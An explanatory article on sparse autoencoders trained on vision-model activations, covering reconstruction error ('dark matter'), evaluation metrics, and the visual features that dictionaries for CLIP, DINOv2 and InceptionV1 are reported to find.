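# Sparse autoencoders on vision models and what their reconstruction error leaves out

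## What is a sparse autoencoder on a vision model, and what is its reconstruction error?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. In a vision model, an activation is a long vector of numbers that a layer computes for one image or one part of an image. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers. An SAE approximates the activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection called the dictionary. Many of these directions respond to something recognisable, such as dental imagery or sand. A single dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on a given input, is called a feature.

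The sum of features never matches the activation exactly. The difference between them is the reconstruction error, which some researchers call "dark matter". Explaining a vision model through its features covers only the part of the activation that the sum reproduces, so the size and content of the error matter. Little is lost if the error is noise, but if it contains information about a surface's texture or an object's position in the frame, the features omit part of what the model represents about the image.

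### From an image to activations

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), the type of network that most of this work studies. A ViT cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, a $224 \times 224$ image cut into $32 \times 32$ squares gives 49 patches. The network flattens the pixel values of each patch into one list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a patch token, a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size). Each place in the sequence has its own learned vector, called a position embedding, which the network adds to the patch token at that place.

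The model also places a class token (CLS), which doesn't correspond to any patch, before the patch tokens. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers. Its final state is used to represent the whole image.

Each layer then has two steps. An attention step (MSA below) moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there. With LN for a normalisation step, and $z_\ell$ for the tokens after layer $\ell$:

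$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. They were describing language models, but vision transformers have the same additive structure. Researchers most often train an SAE on the residual stream at one chosen layer. The residual stream is unrelated to the reconstruction error, which is also commonly called the "residual".

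Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A patch token halfway through a ViT can therefore be the sum of what the patch shows, where the patch sits, and whatever attention has brought in from elsewhere. An SAE has to reconstruct the whole sum, regardless of which part a researcher cares about.

A convolutional network (CNN), an older design than the ViT, produces an activation map, which is a grid of locations with a vector of channel values at each. Every layer computes the vector at one location from nearby locations only and uses the same weights everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the map with it. In a ViT, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, the attention steps are global and the position embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the model has to learn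 spatial relations from scratch. An SAE can treat the vector at each grid location of a CNN much as it treats a patch token, but the CNN's grid already records location, whereas a ViT has to keep at least some of that information in the vectors.

### How CLIP and DINOv2 learn

What an activation contains depends on the training objective. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder ends in a linear map into a shared space. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ true pairings and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs.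 Radford and colleagues trained five CNN image encoders and three ViT image encoders.

DINOv2 learns from images alone. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, where the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. One part of the loss compares class tokens. The student and the teacher receive different crops of the same image, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The other part compares patches. The student receives the image with some patches masked, the teacher receives all the patches, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output at the masked places. An automatic pipeline selected the 142 million training images from a much larger pool for their similarity to curated collections. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) presents a larger successor with a remedy for patch-level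 feature maps that degrade during long training.

DINOv2's loss requires patch tokens to describe their own patches. CLIP's loss doesn't directly require this, because it acts on one vector per image, which in the ViT versions comes from the class token. Oquab and colleagues make a related argument against learning from text: captions only approximate what is in an image, so a model trained on them may never learn fine pixel-level information. Both points suggest that DINOv2's patch tokens hold more local detail than CLIP's, which would give an SAE more detail to reconstruct or miss. This is an inference from the training objectives, though, and a model can easily retain information it wasn't trained to keep.

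### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on patch activations from CLIP and DINOv2. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ features, their SAE computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

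The encoder, on the left, gives each feature a strength, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its strength, sums the results and adds a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get the approximation $\hat{x}$.

The dictionary is much larger than the activation. One of the SAEs that Stevens and colleagues trained has 24,576 features for CLIP activations of 768 numbers, a ratio of 32. The dictionary is this large because of a hypothesis called superposition, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) sets out for language models. Under this hypothesis, a network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions and relying on only a few occurring at a time. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations add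 up to the same activation, and sparsity makes it possible to prefer one of them.

The training loss therefore has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but a count gives no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum of strengths instead.

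The substitute has a side effect. Suppose an activation is exactly $a$ times one feature's direction (of length one), and the feature takes strength $f$. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. So the SAE has found the right feature and still reconstructs it too weakly, by the same amount every time. Part of the error of an L1-trained SAE is shrinkage of this kind and has nothing to do with missing features. (There is also a loophole: an SAE could lower the penalty for free by making its strengths small and its decoder directions long. Bricken and colleagues close it by fixing the directions at length one.)

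*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the L1 penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder trains on squared error alone. Without the penalty, feature activations are no longer pulled towards zero, and researchers can choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it.

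TopK uses the same number of features, $k$, for every token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a rule, BatchTopK, that keeps the $n \times k$ largest feature values across a batch of $n$ activations, so one activation can use more than $k$ features and another fewer. On a language model, the number per activation ranged from one to more than 80. A patch of clear sky would presumably need fewer features than a patch of crowded street, but the paper's experiments cover only text. After training, the result for one image should not depend on the others in its batch, so the paper replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold, calculated by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over many batches.

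All these variants can end up with dead features, entries that never become active. Dead features affect the error because they leave the dictionary with fewer usable entries than its nominal size. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of a dictionary can be dead without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a small extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the current error. With both measures, only 7% of the features in a 16-million-feature dictionary were dead. Bricken and colleagues instead periodically reset dead features toward activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.

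### The error, worked by hand

The reconstruction error is the vector

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

By definition $x = \hat{x} + e$, so a researcher who keeps $e$ can recover $x$ exactly. Stevens and colleagues rely on this when they edit a model. They change a feature's strength, decode again, and add the old error back before passing the result on, so whatever the SAE failed to describe stays unchanged.

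A small example shows what ends up in $e$. The activation is $x = (2, 2, 1)$, whose squared length is $4 + 4 + 1 = 9$, and the dictionary has four directions, each of length one. The biases are zero, and the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with $x$.

| Dictionary entry | Direction | Score on $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.8 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.4 |
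| D | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.4 |

With $k = 1$, the autoencoder keeps only A. The approximation is $2.8 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.68, 2.24, 0)$, and the error is $e = (0.32, -0.24, 1)$. The error's squared length is $0.1024 + 0.0576 + 1 = 1.16$, or 12.9% of the original vector's squared length of 9.

Most of that error comes from the third coordinate, which contributes 1 of the 1.16. The dictionary has an entry for this component, B, which stayed off only because A was stronger. If A stood for "dog" and B for a faint fur texture, the approximation would contain the dog without the texture, yet still capture 87% of the original vector's squared length. With $k = 2$, the texture comes back and the error falls to 0.16, or 1.8% of the squared length, and with $k = 3$ the error is zero.

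The toy example is simpler than a real dictionary because A, B and C are at right angles, so switching one on does not disturb the others. Tens of thousands of directions in 768 dimensions have to overlap, and the strength of one feature then affects how well the others fit. Squared error still favours strong components, because an SAE reduces it most by capturing whatever makes activations long or variable. The SAE can miss a weak component completely with little increase in error. Whether texture and position are weak components in actual vision models has to be tested.

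### Measuring the error

Over a whole dataset the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With $\mu$ for the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always predicting the mean activation. Gao and colleagues normalise their errors by the same baseline. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Explained variance is one minus the FVU, so an SAE that explains 90% of the variance has an FVU of 0.1.

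An FVU means little without the L0, the average number of features active on one token. For a TopK SAE, L0 is $k$. The error shrinks as more features are active and, as the toy showed, vanishes once there are enough to span the space. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, includes L1-trained SAEs for all twelve layers of a CLIP model with 768-number activations. On the residual stream at eleven of those layers, the average L0 is above 1,000. A reconstruction that uses more features than the activation has numbers can be very accurate and still simplify nothing. Gao and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$, which would be just as uninformative because it could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate entry for each.

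Some papers report cosine similarity between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ as well, and it is easy to misread. Cosine compares directions and ignores lengths. To turn it into an error, rescale $\hat{x}$ by whatever factor $s$ brings it closest to $x$. That factor is $s = x \cdot \hat{x} / \|\hat{x}\|^2$, and what remains is

$$\|x - s\hat{x}\|^2 = \|x\|^2 (1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

Even with the best scaling, a cosine of 0.9 between an activation and its reconstruction leaves an error of $1 - 0.81 = 19\%$ of the activation's squared length. Any other scaling, such as the shrunken strengths of an L1-trained SAE, leaves a larger error. In the toy case the cosine is $2.8/3 \approx 0.933$, and $1 - 0.933^2$ is the same 12.9% as before.

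A second, worse problem arises because activations in a real network often share a large common component, so they all point in roughly the same direction. Suppose the mean activation has length 10, and each image adds its own deviation of length 1 at right angles to the mean. A useless SAE that outputs the mean for every image has a cosine similarity of $10/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.995$ with the true activations and misses only about 1% of their squared length. But its FVU is 1, because variance is measured around the mean, and the SAE has captured none of the differences between images.

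Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's class token. For the SAE after the first layer, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction is 0.980, which at the best scaling would leave about 4% of the squared length unexplained. The same SAE explains 82% of the variance, so it misses 18%. Such a gap is likely here because the class token starts out identical for every image, and one layer may not change it much. Subtracting the mean before taking the cosine removes most of the discrepancy. Stevens and colleagues subtract the mean before training, then scale each activation to length one. Such preprocessing varies between papers, which is another reason to be careful when comparing their error figures.

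### Where the method and the phrase "dark matter" come from

The idea began with images. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for a way to describe natural photographs as sums of a few learned elements. The resulting elements were localised, oriented and selective for scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, then studied the case with more elements than input dimensions, as in every SAE described above. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to the activations of language models and cited the 1997 work for the underlying problem. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer transformer the same year. They chose an SAE over stronger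 classical algorithms partly because it scales to billions of examples, and partly because they were concerned that a stronger method might recover features the network itself cannot access.

SAEs for CLIP followed in 2024. Oddly, replacing the true activation near the end of the network with an early SAE's approximation lowered CLIP's loss. Joseph and colleagues later saw the same effect with some of their own SAEs. Gytis Daujotas built another SAE for the image encoder of the image generator Kandinsky and used it to steer the generated images.

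The phrase "dark matter" dates from the same year, and its meaning has since shifted. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used it for features too rare for any dictionary to have found. An SAE with 13 million live features on the language model Claude had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops there, so Olah reasoned that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses the phrase for the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, and so for the vector $e$. The two ideas overlap only partly. A feature that occurs once in ten million images adds almost nothing to the average error, however interesting it is. The vector $e$ can also be large for reasons unrelated to rarity, such as shrinkage, a small $k$,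 or structure in the activations that no short sum of directions can express.

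## Which visual features do these dictionaries find?

Researchers have found dictionary features for colours, textures, edges, curves, positions in the frame, object parts and whole object categories. A sum of features can therefore express some information about texture and position. If part of either ends up in the reconstruction error, it isn't because SAEs can't represent that kind of information at all.

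Most of these findings depend on a person looking at the images or patches that activate a feature most strongly and deciding what they have in common. This works well for a feature that responds only to whales, but less well for one that responds to a texture that nearly always comes in the same colour.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Earlier attempts to interpret vision models studied neurons rather than dictionaries. A neuron is one number in the activation vector, which in a CNN means one channel. Around 2020, a group of researchers tried to reverse engineer InceptionV1 by working out what each neuron responds to. InceptionV1 is a CNN that classifies the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million labelled images in 1,000 classes. Many neurons were polysemantic (they responded to several unrelated things), which slowed the project. The researchers had the best understanding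 of the curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, though they found no detector for some orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied L1-trained SAEs to five early layers of the network. Gorton looked for curve detectors by measuring how strongly each feature responded to synthetic curves of different orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations those neurons didn't cover. This is better evidence than a set of top-activating images because Gorton controlled what varied between stimuli.

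The SAEs also split up some polysemantic neurons. One neuron responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The dictionary divides it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Another neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this double-curve feature was an SAE failure, and trained two more SAEs with heavier L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature got weaker and the single-curve features got stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the features a researcher finds depend partly on the L1 penalty.

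Gorton describes the work as a very early report that gives examples without systematically defending the general trend. One of its assumptions turned out to be wrong. Some InceptionV1 layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton trained the SAEs for two layers on one branch each, expecting a feature to stay within the branch that suited it best. When Gorton later trained an SAE on all the branches of one layer, even the feature most concentrated on the original branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and many features seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main finding still holds, but an SAE trained on one branch will miss features that are spread over several.

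*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses TopK SAEs to study branch specialization and also reports examples of superposition across layers. By then, much of the other work had moved to vision transformers.

### Features at every layer of a vision transformer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers far more features. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained on labelled images. At each layer they picked an SAE with an FVU below 0.15. They divided the error by the activation's squared length instead of its variance, which makes the threshold somewhat looser. They then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

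Before labelling the features, the researchers checked whether they were interpretable. They rated a random mix of 640 features and neurons per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Sixteen students from outside the field followed the same procedure. Both groups rated features as much more interpretable than neurons at every layer. The middle layers were harder to interpret than the early and late ones because their features often represented abstract things, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point.

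The labels progress from colours and lines in the early layers to object parts and whole objects in the later ones. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but doesn't respond when the same corner is split across several patches. A few layers deeper, one feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals. The researchers could interpret the early features only after they looked at the top patches as well as the top images, because an early feature may be active on a single patch, in which case the rest of the image doesn't help to identify it.

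Researchers tested a ViT for curve detectors by repeating the synthetic test used on InceptionV1, with images that contained a curve in each patch. Each curve detector in the second layer responded to a specific angle, and together the detectors covered all angles.

They found position detectors by a statistical rule. Let $r_p$ be the fraction of images in which a feature is active at patch $p$, let $r$ be its overall rate of activity, and let $T$ be the number of patches. The mutual information between activity and position is

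$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p \log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

A feature that is equally active everywhere has $I = 0$. One that is always active in the left half of the image and never in the right half has $I = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. The researchers counted every feature above 0.05 as a position detector. This rule favours broad detectors. On a grid of 196 patches, a feature that is always active at only one patch reaches only about 0.03, although it specifies position as precisely as a feature can. The researchers report that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results, because position detectors were clearly separated from the other features.

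In the early layers, the position detectors respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and in later layers they become more diffuse. Their summed average activations cover the entire grid. The paper's introduction describes this coverage of all angles and positions as proved, but the evidence is a set of response curves and summed activation maps. A full map shows that every patch has some position detector active on it, but not that the features distinguish each patch from its neighbours or that the SAE's approximation preserves position as accurately as the original activation.

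To link features across layers, the residual replacement model replaces the residual stream at each layer with the SAE's features and one extra node for the reconstruction error, then uses gradients to estimate how much each node affects the nodes in the next layer. For one curve detector, the resulting diagram starts with colour contrasts, which combine into lines and then into curves, much as researchers had found in InceptionV1. Another diagram shows a feature that responds to the left side of an object. Its inputs include position detectors from earlier layers and the error node of the previous layer, so in at least this case, some of the information behind a position-related feature was in the part that the SAE did not reconstruct.

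### What three tasks use from a DINOv2 dictionary

Because a list of labelled features doesn't show which ones matter, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined in *Into the Rabbit Hull* which features of one large dictionary contribute to classification, segmentation (assigning each part of an image to a category) and depth estimation.

The study used the Base size of DINOv2, which has 261 tokens per image: 256 patch tokens, the class token and four register tokens. Register tokens, like the class token, belong to no patch and are meant for global processing. The dictionary has 32,000 features and uses BatchTopK with eight active features per token. It explains more than 88% of the variance.

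Training an ordinary SAE twice on the same data can produce different features. To make the dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues condensed the activations from 1.4 million ImageNet images into 128,000 cluster centres, and made each of the 32,000 directions a weighted average of those centres, with non-negative weights. A direction therefore can't point to a region where the model never produces activations.

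For each task they trained a linear probe, a linear model that reads the answer from the activations. Suppose the probe's weights for one output are $w$. With $f_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ for its direction, the output (leaving out constants) is

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

A feature's contribution to the probe's output is its strength times the alignment between its direction and the probe, $w$. Fel and colleagues measure a feature's importance by its average contribution. Their calculation replaces the activation with its reconstruction, so it omits the error's contribution, $w \cdot e$. We can use it to rank the features against one another, but we can't use it to tell whether a task also relies on the error.

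Classification draws on the widest range of features. For several ImageNet classes, such as rabbit, fox and cat, the three most important features include one that Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" feature, which is active across most of the image except on the animal. Unlike a background detector, it disappears when the animal does. They tested this by hiding random parts of an image and measuring how the feature's strength changed, using 8,000 passes through the model for each explanation. The animal affected the feature's strength most, even though the feature is weakest there.

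Attention can explain this, since it lets a patch token carry information from anywhere in the image. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence over many patches makes classification more robust when something hides part of the object, but they didn't test that explanation. Whatever the reason, the masking result means that a heat map shows where a feature is active, but the part of the image that causes the activity may be somewhere else.

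Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found what looks like the same kind of feature in DINOv3. They note that the feature is active on the object, only more weakly than on the background, and that heat maps make it look absent there because the colours are rescaled. So "everywhere except on the object" may be too strong a description, at least for DINOv3.

Segmentation uses a narrower set of features. The 50 most important are all active along the edges of objects, for example on animal ears, the sides of towers or the spines of sea urchins. Their directions lie close together in the dictionary.

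Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and measured how the 100 features most important for depth reacted. They used a local median filter to suppress shadows, a global blur to remove fine detail, a high-pass filter to emphasise geometric patterns, a filter that kept soft edges, and a warp that distorted perspective. The features fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, to shadows and gradients of light, and to sudden changes in the amount of fine detail or texture. Many features were sensitive to more than one of these. Vision scientists know all three as cues to depth in a single image, and DINOv2 learned them without any training on depth.

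The dictionary also contains hundreds of features that are active only on register tokens. These respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. Three other features are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is at the left, the right or the bottom of the image. Fel and colleagues treat these always-active features as one sign that DINOv2's activations are not purely sparse sums, and they propose a different geometry.

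### Measuring whether a feature has one meaning

Labelling thousands of features by eye is slow and subjective. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose an automatic measure, the monosemanticity score, of how similar the images that activate a feature are. They use a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, to compute the cosine similarity between every pair of images in a large set. They then rescale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1. The score is the average similarity across all pairs, with each pair weighted by the product of the feature's rescaled activations on the two images.

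Suppose a feature has strength 1 on two photographs of koalas and strength 0.1 on a photograph of a ruler. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the ruler. The koala pair has weight 1 and the other two pairs each have weight 0.1, so the score is $0.9/1.2 = 0.75$. If the feature also had strength 1 on the ruler, the score would fall to $0.9/3 = 0.3$.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They asked 71 people to compare two grids of 16 top images and choose the one that looked more focused on a single thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was slightly better than chance when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but it rose above 90% for the largest differences.

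In the widest SAEs trained on the class token of a large CLIP model, which have 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, the best feature scored a perfect 1.00, while the best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01. CLIP's neurons average 0.0135, and the SAE features average between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the dictionary. The typical SAE feature is therefore clearly better than the typical neuron, but far below the best SAE feature. A perfect score is also easier to get for a very rare feature. If a feature is active on only two images in the set and they are near-duplicates, it scores close to 1.

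Part of the improvement comes from sparsity itself. Even in a dictionary no wider than the activation, about 90% of the features scored better than the neurons. Allowing fewer active features raised the scores further but made the reconstruction worse. Explained variance was 74.9% with 50 active features and 31.3% with one. Tuning a dictionary for single-meaning features may therefore leave more of the activation in the error.

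The score also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. With a smaller CLIP model in place of DINOv2, the neurons average about 0.48 and the SAE features mostly between 0.52 and 0.63. A more basic limitation is that the encoder compares whole images. A feature for stripes might be active on zebras, pedestrian crossings and shirts. It would probably score low despite having a single clear meaning, because the photographs have little else in common. The same is true of a feature that marks the left edge of the frame. The score is therefore a better measure for features of objects and scenes than for features of texture or position.

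Comparing features with an existing hierarchy of categories has a similar bias. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used WordNet, a tree of concepts that includes ImageNet's classes. In this tree, a Pembroke corgi is a corgi and a corgi is a dog. They trained 40 SAEs, one for the class token at each layer of a large DINOv2 model. For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. The feature's coverage is the fraction of ImageNet classes in that category that activate it. A feature activated by all the sharks and rays and nothing else has a coverage of 1, while one activated only by a cat and a lorry has a coverage close to 0.

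At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. By layer 36, 90 of the dictionary's 12,288 features (under 1%) responded to several classes that exactly matched a category, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. A single stray class can keep a feature from matching, but small categories are easier to match. ImageNet has only two whale classes, for example, so a feature needs to respond to just those two.

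Pach and colleagues tried something similar with iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs of species. They used a Matryoshka SAE, which reconstructs the activation several times, first from a small group of features and then from larger groups that each contain the previous one. This should make the smallest group learn the most general features. They chose group sizes to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the data. For each feature, they took the images that activate it most and measured how deep in the tree of life their closest shared ancestor is. The average depths for the five levels were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. The features tend to become more specific, though not steadily, and the three features in the first group are much more specific than a kingdom.

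Researchers can use labels for regions of an image to test where a feature is active as well as what it responds to. The segmentation result for DINOv2 uses such labels indirectly, because the border features align with a segmentation probe. Other researchers have used an object detector to find the region that matches a feature's written description, then measured how much that region overlaps with the one where the feature is active. Gu and colleagues found this measure too coarse for subtle features. On a dataset of birds, they gave an AI model progressively more kinds of evidence for writing its descriptions, but the overlap stayed between 0.232 and 0.248 and did not consistently improve.

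### When texture and colour occur together

A feature's top images can't show which of two properties it responds to if the two always appear together. If every speckled breast in the dataset is also brown, a feature for speckles and a feature for brown will have nearly the same top images and be active on the same patches. Gu and colleagues describe two features that are active on almost identical regions, one for whether a pattern is present and the other for how dense it is. In another example, a feature seems from its top images to respond to pale tail feathers, but the images would fit a feature for the tail's pose or for birds in flight just as well.

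Their solution is to change the feature and look at the result. They multiply the strength $f_k$ of feature $k$ by a factor $\gamma$, decode the activation with and without this change, and add the difference to the original patch token. Everything else cancels, which leaves

$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\,f_k\,d_k$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and $\gamma = 4$ makes it four times as strong. The reconstruction error stays in $x'$ unchanged, as it does in the edits by Stevens and colleagues. Gu and colleagues edit only the patches where the feature is most active, then pass the tokens through the model's last layer and a separate decoder that turns patch tokens back into an image. Strengthening the tail feature made the tail whiter, which settled what the feature represents.

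To test whether such pictures help in general, they trained SAEs on patch tokens from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 (a model that, like CLIP, learns from images and text). They used two bird datasets (NABirds and CUB), a car dataset, and ImageNet. For each combination, they picked 1,000 features and five pairs of images per feature. The two images in a pair are very similar overall, but one activates the feature much more than the other. An AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received some evidence about the feature and had to pick the image that activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. "Bottom images" are those that activate the feature least, and the written description in the first column of results comes from the top images. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

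| Dataset and model | Written description | Top images | Top images and edits | Top and bottom images | Top images, bottom images and edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
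| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Top images alone give an accuracy of only 61% to 67.4% on birds and cars. Adding the bottom images, which take almost no effort to collect, raises accuracy by 3.9 to 6.9 points, and adding the edited images as well raises it by another 1.1 to 1.8 points. Most of the benefit comes from seeing some contrast, and an ordinary photograph without the property provides much of it.

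On ImageNet, the edits either barely changed accuracy or lowered it. With DINOv3, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 71.4% when Gu and colleagues added edits to the top images, and from 76.9% to 76.2% when they added them to both top and bottom images. With SigLIP 2, it rose by about half a percentage point, which could be chance with 5,000 pairs. ImageNet's categories are broad, so the top images already make most features fairly easy to recognise. This leaves less confusion for edits to clear up, which explains the small gain with SigLIP 2 better than the loss with DINOv3.

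The edits also did little to improve written descriptions. In a smaller test with 200 features, descriptions based on top and bottom images led to 67.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% when the edits were added. When the AI model saw the images directly, the edits raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. Gu and colleagues think one short sentence can't hold the extra detail, which would be a problem for any catalogue that describes visual features in words.

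Even with all the evidence, the AI model was wrong on at least about a quarter of the pairs. Some of these mistakes may be its own, and the pairs are difficult by design. The test also leaves out features that are often active on the background, so it doesn't cover "Elsewhere" features and probably covers few position detectors.

The edited images aren't fully reliable either. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the vision model, patch features had changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. A visible change in an image is therefore a useful clue to what a feature represents, but the decoder may have lost part of the edit or introduced other changes.

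## How do dictionaries for image patches differ from dictionaries for the class token?

Researchers can train an SAE on a vision transformer's class token or on its patch tokens. Each image has one class token, so a class-token SAE describes the image as a whole. One of its features may be active because the image contains a hen, but the feature's strength is a single number and doesn't show where the hen is. A patch SAE shows where each feature is active, but researchers have to combine the patches to describe the whole image.

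The class token may also hold little information about position. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes a network trained to generate an image whose DINOv2 class token matched that of a photograph of a dog. The result had the right subject and textures, but not the dog's pose or position. DINOv2's training makes this likely, since it pushes the class tokens of different crops of an image towards the same output. One failed inversion isn't proof, because the token could encode position in a form that the generator couldn't use. But if the token does lack this information, an SAE could reconstruct it perfectly without representing position, because reconstruction error measures only what the SAE loses from the token.

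### How PatchSAE localises a feature

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE called PatchSAE on all 197 tokens of CLIP-B/16, which are the class token and one token for each patch in a 14 × 14 grid. PatchSAE has 49,152 features, uses an L1 penalty, and takes as input the residual stream after the second-to-last layer. To localise a feature, they multiply each patch of the image by the feature's activation there, so that only the active patches stay visible. In two photographs of hens in different settings, the same feature was active on both hens, while other features marked differences such as a yellow colour or a net.

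To describe a whole image, they count the tokens on which a feature is active. With $f_s(x_j)$ for the strength of feature $s$ on token $j$, the score is

$$a_s = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[f_s(x_j) > 0.2\big]$$

A feature active on 60 patches of grass scores 60, while a feature active on one patch containing an eye scores 1, however strongly it activates. A small detail can therefore be missing from the image-level description even though the patch-level map contains it.

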